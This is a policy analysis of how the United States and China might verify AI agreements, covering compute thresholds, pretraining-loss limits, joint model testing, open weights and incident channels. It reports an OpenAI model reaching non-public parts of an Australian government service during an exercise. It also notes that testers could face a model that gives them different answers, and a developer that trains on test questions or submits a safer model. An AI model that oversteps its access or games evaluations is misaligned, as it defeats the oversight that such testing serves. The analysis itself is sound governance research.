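| | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |

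A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations weakens as training becomes more efficient. After a year, a country that obeys it can build a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations when the limit was set. A model that would have just reached the limit at the start now needs only 4,800 chips, far too few for satellites to find the data centre reliably. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Faster chips shrink the sites further, and a developer can also spread one training run over several buildings.

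The sixfold figure is an average from past models, and the pace may have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Since early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't measure efficiency directly, since bigger training runs also lower the loss, but it is a reason not to count on a steady sixfold gain.

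The best evidence that a limit of 10²⁶ operations is already too high comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He warned that a regulatory threshold at that level could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. In the example above, a training run of that size needs only about 2,900 chips.

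On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶, which is consistent with Anthropic's use of the word "most". Other developers may also be less efficient. But one company is enough to show that a capable model can be trained with less compute than the limit, and outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

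Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest threshold would remain effective the longest as algorithms improve, but it would need the most intrusive checks.

Governments could instead try to restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that monitoring known chips cannot rule out such research in secret data centres. Baker and colleagues think that no fixed limit on compute can last indefinitely, but that verification can give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build similar models.

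**Limits on loss.** In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such limits would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably have a high loss on ordinary text and so stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside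 other measures.

A limit on loss would also be hard to verify in an agreement with China. Satellites can at least detect large data centres, but measuring a model's loss requires access to the model.

### Testing models before and after release

Each government could test its own companies' models in parallel, using an agreed method, and send the other the results. Neither would need access to the other's models, but each would have to trust the other's report. In a joint test, each side could run its own questions on the other's models.

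Joint testing is technically possible on a small scale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran agreed software on private data without revealing the data to each other. The trial used security features already in some Nvidia chips. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on them against a determined attack by the United States or China. The participants also wanted the trial to succeed.

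A dishonest developer could submit a safer model than the one it planned to release, or train its model on the test questions. Testers can make such training harder by keeping some questions secret. They would have to keep some secret anyway, because questions about biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information. Testing a model through its public website is even less reliable, because the developer might recognise the testers and give them different answers.

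**Open-weight models.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test it without permission. Americans can therefore examine Chinese open-weight models more easily than the Chinese can examine many American models. But the weights do not show how much compute or what data the developer used, or whether the developer has a better, unreleased model.

A promise not to publish dangerous weights would be easy to check but hard to enforce. The other side would see a breach within hours, but by then people around the world would have copies that nobody could recall. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, which takes far too few chips for any of these methods to detect. Verifying the promise, in the sense of detecting a breach in time to respond, would therefore require someone to test the model before its release.

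### Military and civilian AI look alike

Military use is the hardest to check. Software may be the only difference between a drone that needs a person's approval to fire and one that doesn't, and the drone's owner could change that software after the inspectors leave. The 1998 promise on missile targeting had the same weakness. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years of work.

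*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that limits on a technology with both military and civilian uses are hardest to agree on when the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect a violation. If the technology is widely integrated, that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

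An AI agreement would be hard to monitor for two reasons. The same chips can be used to run a shopping assistant and, hours later, to plan air strikes, and the data centres that house them hold many unrelated secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection, the first problem raises the minimum level of monitoring that an agreement needs, and the second lowers the maximum that a government will accept.

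Rules on large training runs would disturb less of the economy than rules on AI use, because many organisations use AI but few can train a frontier model. Training one has required large numbers of specialised chips, and the advantage shrinks as that number falls.

### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Critics think that all of this is beside the point. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that AI is not a weapon but a general capability. One model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in a day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They add that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and they want Washington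 to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains the argument about counting.)

They are right about use, and largely right about weights, which anyone can copy. Their argument is weaker on chips. The export ban they recommend also depends on knowing where chips go, and they themselves complain about smuggling. If the United States can enforce the ban, it can count at least some chips, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the same methods could help monitor an agreement. But a cap could fail completely if one hidden data centre were enough to build the forbidden model, whereas an export ban can do some good even if many chips are smuggled, because each chip it stops is one fewer for China.

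Some commitments can be checked without counting anything. Governments can agree to exchange testing methods, publish safety rules for their own companies, or contribute money and computers to a shared project, and each can see whether the other has done so. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify projects with pooled resources. They also think sharing knowledge about AI risks is feasible if the government that shares it can tolerate the chance of misuse. Checking these commitments would not show that a country had stopped building a dangerous model.

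A promise to report AI incidents doesn't require a count either, but it can be only partly checked. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network and no warning came, the company might find the evidence on its own computers. An accident that stayed inside an American laboratory would leave no evidence in China, and Beijing would probably learn of it only through a leak, its spies or publication by the developer.

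## Which AI commitments have realistic prospects?

The AI commitments with the best prospects are those that each government would largely carry out for its own reasons, such as stopping AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Limits on training frontier models have the poorest prospects, because a country that kept its word could fall far behind one that cheated. The prospects of several other commitments are hard to judge, including the incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026.

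### Four tests from the record

Past promises between the United States and China suggest four questions to ask about a new one:

- Would each side do this for its own reasons? China kept its class-wide ban on fentanyl drugs after the reward for it had gone, partly because the Chinese state had no use for the trade.
- Can the other side see a breach? Nobody could tell whether either military had kept the 1998 promise on missile targeting.
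- How much does the honest side lose if the other cheats?
- Can the promise survive a quarrel over Taiwan or chips? In 2022 China suspended drug talks but left its drug laws in force.

The questions about breaches and losses belong together. Suppose a government gains *G* from an agreement if the other side keeps it, and loses *L*, compared with having no agreement, if the other side cheats. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its word, the agreement is worth making when

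*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A 9 percent chance of compliance is enough if the possible loss is a tenth of the gain, but the chance has to be above 95 percent if the loss is 20 times the gain. Detecting a breach early reduces the possible loss, because the honest side can stop complying before it has lost much.

| Candidate | Each side's own reasons | Can the other side see a breach? | Honest side's loss if the other cheats | Survives a quarrel? | Prospects |
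|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Mixed | Only if the harm crosses the border | Small | Uncertain | Fair |
| Human control of nuclear use | Strong | No | Very small | Yes | Good |
| Limits on autonomous military action | Weak | Rarely | Large in a war | No | Poor |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Strong, except for open models | Publication, yes; theft, often not | Moderate | Uncertain | Fair |
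| Biological and chemical safeguards | Strong | Mostly, in public models | Small | Yes, if each side makes them law | Good |
| Joint repair of open-source software flaws | Strong for companies, mixed for spies | Repairs, yes; hoarded flaws, no | Moderate | Probably | Fair |
| Exchange of testing methods | Fairly strong | Yes | Small to moderate | Meetings may stop | Fair to good |
| Limits or pauses on training | Weak at present | Only partly | Very large | No | Poor |

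The ratings are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. Promises that require little tend to rate higher, but a government changes little by promising what it would do anyway.

### The close calls

The two governments have agreed on a channel for incident notices, but it is unclear whether either will use it. Warning the other side can be in a government's own interest. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack unless Washington warned it. But sending a warning also means admitting a failure, and a leader may prefer to stay silent when tensions are high.

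For a channel on AI incidents, a lot depends on what counts as an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines one as a distinct event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. Few known events would qualify. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The event crossed a border but was hardly an emergency. Elmgren and Koh also recommend regular exchanges between emergencies, which could cover such cases and give officials practice with the channel.

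A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has good prospects, although neither side can verify it. A country that leaves the decision to use them to a person loses nothing by promising to do so, even if the other country is lying. This reasoning applies much less to warning and targeting, where software offers real military advantages.

**Autonomous weapons.** AI's military advantages are the main reason to expect little agreement on limiting its use in conventional forces. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear use "a class of one" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* because he can think of no other military capability where both governments would willingly forgo the benefits of AI. Taiwan makes agreement even harder, since each military would want its fastest weapons in a war over the island.

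Rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near the other side's forces are more realistic. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, notes that an American commission on AI proposed such an agreement, based on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Each side could film a breach. But these rules would govern how a drone moves without limiting what it may decide. China's risky intercepts also surged while similar rules for pilots were in force.

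**Dangerous models and biological safeguards.** Both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make weapons. They could try to keep the most dangerous models out of terrorists' hands, or require models to refuse dangerous requests. A company would lose very little business by refusing, because almost no honest customer needs help growing a pathogen. Withholding a model's weights could deprive a Chinese company of its main way of winning users.

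*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) observes that almost all Chinese models are open source and that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold China back. Washington also encourages American companies to publish open models. A promise to protect unpublished weights from theft and to test models for biological risks before publishing them would suit both governments better than a general promise to restrict open models.

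Either side could check whether the other's public models refuse harmful requests by asking both countries' models the same questions. But users can remove the safeguards from an open model. A legal requirement to test models before release would help with this problem, and it could stay in force if talks were suspended, as China's fentanyl controls did. China already requires models to be registered and tested, so the United States may have more legal work to do.

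**Software flaws.** Companies in both countries run the same open-source software, so an American who repairs a flaw in it also protects Chinese banks, without any agreement. Closer cooperation soon raises the question of who can use the AI models that find such flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix them. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

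The two governments could still promise to report serious software flaws to the software's maintainers. Intelligence agencies on both sides would dislike this because they use unreported flaws to break into foreign networks. Neither government could tell which flaws the other's agencies were holding back.

Sharing **testing methods** risks teaching a rival too much. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack can also help train a model to plan one. Research on how models work internally has also occasionally led to more efficient designs. The same problem arose after the Chinese rocket failures of 1996, when American engineers' advice on a launch accident might also have improved Chinese missiles.

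In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want its adversaries to use it too. Nobody can measure either percentage that precisely, but this rule of thumb does exclude techniques that would add far more capability than safety. RAND considers it safer to discuss less technical matters, such as incident reporting and risk management. It thinks Americans could learn from China, whose AI regulations already require some incident reporting.

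Sharing safety technology with a rival has a nuclear precedent. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It declined to share them with Pakistan, partly because Pakistan might then have kept its weapons at higher readiness. RAND adds that a lack of earlier contact between experts impeded similar cooperation with China. This is a reason to hold meetings between US and Chinese AI experts even if they produce nothing at first.

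### Thirteen experts and forty documents

In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, published a poll on what an official AI dialogue could achieve. Seven of his respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in Track II dialogues. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on two scales:

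- feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic
- value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both the former officials and the Track II group thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50 percent feasibility (presumably an average above the midpoint of the scale): nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

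Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

The first three overlap so much that their high scores are close to a single result. Software repair is not on this list even though the former officials were confident in it, so respondents may have considered it less important.

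The sample is far too small for a ranking. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points. Even in a random sample of seven, with a standard deviation of one point, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The two groups would have to differ by about 1.2 points on a topic for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

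Kimmel found the officials through his own professional contacts and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals, so the sample was not random. People who have spent years in frustrating talks may expect more frustration, while people who work on AI safety have chosen a career that assumes cooperation can help. Kimmel's definition of feasibility also included a reminder of the "numerous failure modes" of US-China dialogue, which may have lowered scores if respondents saw it. None of the former officials had served on the Chinese side. Kimmel asked respondents whether talks could make progress, not whether a government would keep a promise afterwards.

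In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate texts from the two countries, looked for common ground, and set aside topics that were too sensitive. They recommended that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from non-state groups. They also suggested discussing technical standards for reliability and adversarial testing, in either existing standards bodies or new ones. Companies could work on content provenance, which means showing where an image or text came from, and Track II groups could take up newer ideas about safety.

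Siddiqui and colleagues' results fit Kimmel's on non-state actors, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Kimmel took some of his topics from their work. Official documents also show what governments are willing to say in public, and policy can change quickly. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety in the same month that Siddiqui and colleagues published their paper.

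### Should they sign anything?

In *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit, the American think tank R Street Institute supports talks, a crisis channel and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits. It uses two treaties to explain why.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. When Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, the other countries had spent years planning their navies around the rules. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that AI would be worse than either case, because a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it and there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

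This is a good argument against unverifiable limits on something valuable, but the two examples are less damaging than R Street suggests. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties, and the United States had not built all the ships they allowed, so American budgets had also limited its navy. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because his government saw little military use for them. Soviet cheating was a grave danger, but the convention had not made the United States give up a weapon it wanted.

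China's 1997 promise not to start new nuclear projects in Iran is a good guide to how narrow written promises on AI might fare. China put the promise in a letter, American officials knew what would count as a breach, and China largely kept it. R Street's advice to keep commitments non-binding would change little, since almost all US-China security agreements are already non-binding. China still cited one of these, the 1982 communiqué, against American arms sales to Taiwan for four decades.

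### Acting in parallel

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes cooperation without any bargaining, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and officials would meet to share warnings and methods. Safety work has to continue for years and adapt to each new model, so a government that does it only as a concession will probably do it badly. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials came only to trade safety measures for chips.

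He doesn't expect the Americans to take Chinese assurances on trust. But he argues that over several meetings, experts can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Their judgment would be better than assuming the worst, though it would not prove that China was acting on the risk.

MacCarthy and Schonander similarly want regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. They treat the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. They say Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each country had its own reasons for it.

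Bargaining has worked before, which counts against this view. Xi promised to control fentanyl drugs as a class when Trump offered to postpone a tariff increase, and China gave up its nuclear projects in Iran when it had the prospect of obtaining American reactors. Those bargains secured acts that outsiders could largely recognise, such as a new law or a cancelled contract. Bargaining cannot secure conscientious testing that way. But a legal requirement to test models before release is more like the fentanyl law, and a rule against all bargaining would give up one way of getting it.

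**Chips for safety.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a call to reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Like reactor cooperation, such a deal would give China a continuing benefit, which Washington could withdraw if China broke its word. But reactors did not help China do what it had promised not to do, whereas chips would speed up the AI development that worries the Americans. The United States already offers China some of this benefit by licensing H200 chips without a safety promise in return.

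### Pressure first

McGuire wants mutual constraints eventually but thinks China won't accept serious ones while it believes it can catch up. He would pair a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure", which means closing every gap in the chip controls. Before the May summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind and that tighter controls could increase the lag to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then have a reason to negotiate limits on American AI and would fear that better American models could detect cheating.

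His reasoning about incentives is sound. A government that expects to close a gap loses more by freezing it than one that expects the gap to grow. But the nuclear precedent is discouraging. China had far fewer warheads than the United States for decades and did not accept limits. Kimmel thinks it is now building toward parity quickly because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position, and that it may treat AI the same way. China made written promises in response to the missile sanctions of the 1990s, but Chinese firms kept exporting parts.

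The lead McGuire describes may also be hard to create. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close such models had come to the best American ones, according to Xiao. Washington then argued over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models. Tighter chip controls alone would not stop such copying.

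### A maritime agreement for AI

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes an AI version of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the regular talks on safety at sea that have resumed after every suspension. Participants would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for incident notices, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Existing military channels would handle military AI.

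The maritime talks are a good model for everything on that list except the incident notices, which are closer to a hotline. The talks have survived because officers prepare for them weeks ahead. A notice would have to go out within hours of an incident, when China has often refused to talk.

Elmgren and Koh note that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They propose a channel that would let technical staff pass on facts without waiting for political approval. Notices would be voluntary, and the channel would not be used to argue about who was responsible. They would put it in civilian agencies, such as the State Department and the AI testing centre in the United States, and the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator in China, because they expect military channels to be more vulnerable to political shocks. That may be true, but in August 2022 China suspended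 civilian cooperation on drugs and climate along with its military talks.

Ruhl suggests that such a channel could also carry notice of large training runs or new AI-enabled weapons, much as a 1971 US-Soviet agreement covered both nuclear accidents and advance notice of some missile launches. Notice of training runs or weapons would reveal far more than an accident report does, so it would probably have to wait.

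### Slowing down together

Broader limits have gained support inside the AI industry. By September 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged Washington to raise the subject with Beijing that month. Its five proposals were modest first steps:

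- an "AI red phone"
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat from AI
- a working group on pacing
- a promise to publish research on aligning and controlling models
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The Center's best argument concerns the Communist Party's own interests. A runaway AI model that caused chaos across China would threaten the party's hold on power, and Beijing may think such a model is most likely to come from an American company rushing to beat its rivals. China would then want American restraint even if it trusted its own laboratories. In a post that the Center quotes, Chinese state television set conditions for a discussion rather than refusing one. It asked for a distinction between real security threats and mere competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies such as Anthropic.

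No US-China accord, however, has ever capped a weapon or technology that either country possessed, and verifying a limit on AI training is harder than counting warheads. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying that "the Chinese won't pause", and China could say the same about the Americans. Kimmel discusses a plan for a training pause by 2029 and warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a hidden way to contain it. A bad enough accident could change both governments' minds. McGuire points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, after years of talks without results.

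The Center's proposal on research doesn't need to wait for a crisis. If the United States published its work on controlling AI and China did not, Chinese models might still become safer, which would help Americans too. The possible loss is small as long as the research does little to make models more capable.

### Chinese proposals

Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have made some of the most detailed Chinese suggestions, though neither speaks for the government. Xiao noted in September that the Chinese government had not published a clear agenda of its own, which left Americans to shape much of the discussion.

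She would begin with misuse by non-state groups, where the two countries' interests are closest. The governments could list types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither would accept. Relevant agencies would name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel. Naming a contact takes little effort, and each side would at least know whom to call.

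The negative lists have a poor precedent. Both governments welcomed a UN norm against peacetime attacks on infrastructure in 2015, but years later the United States accused China of infiltrating American infrastructure through the hacking group Volt Typhoon. Lists aimed at criminals would have better prospects than lists that restrict either country's intelligence services.

Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The request is reasonable, since earlier talks have broken down over smaller provocations. But Xi spoke warmly about AI safety in Shenzhen just after the November chip rule, which suggests that the dialogue may withstand such restrictions somewhat better than she feared.

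According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun wants to build on the statement about human control of nuclear weapons by extending it to the other nuclear powers and adding detailed rules on assessing and controlling risk. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines within those systems.

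Extending the statement should be easier than agreeing on red lines, because Britain and France have already made a similar commitment. Like the promise on missile targeting, the red lines could not be verified, because neither military would let the other inspect its command system. They might still be useful if officers explained to each other which tasks they would never give to software, and why. That conversation could have happened in the nuclear talks, but China broke them off over US arms sales to Taiwan, and that dispute is unresolved.

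Cai Cuihong of Fudan University adds a condition that applies to most of these proposals. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States defined alone. Chinese officials made a similar complaint about the missile export rules and read their promises under those rules narrowly. China might comply better with AI testing standards that its own experts helped write, even if those standards were somewhat weaker.
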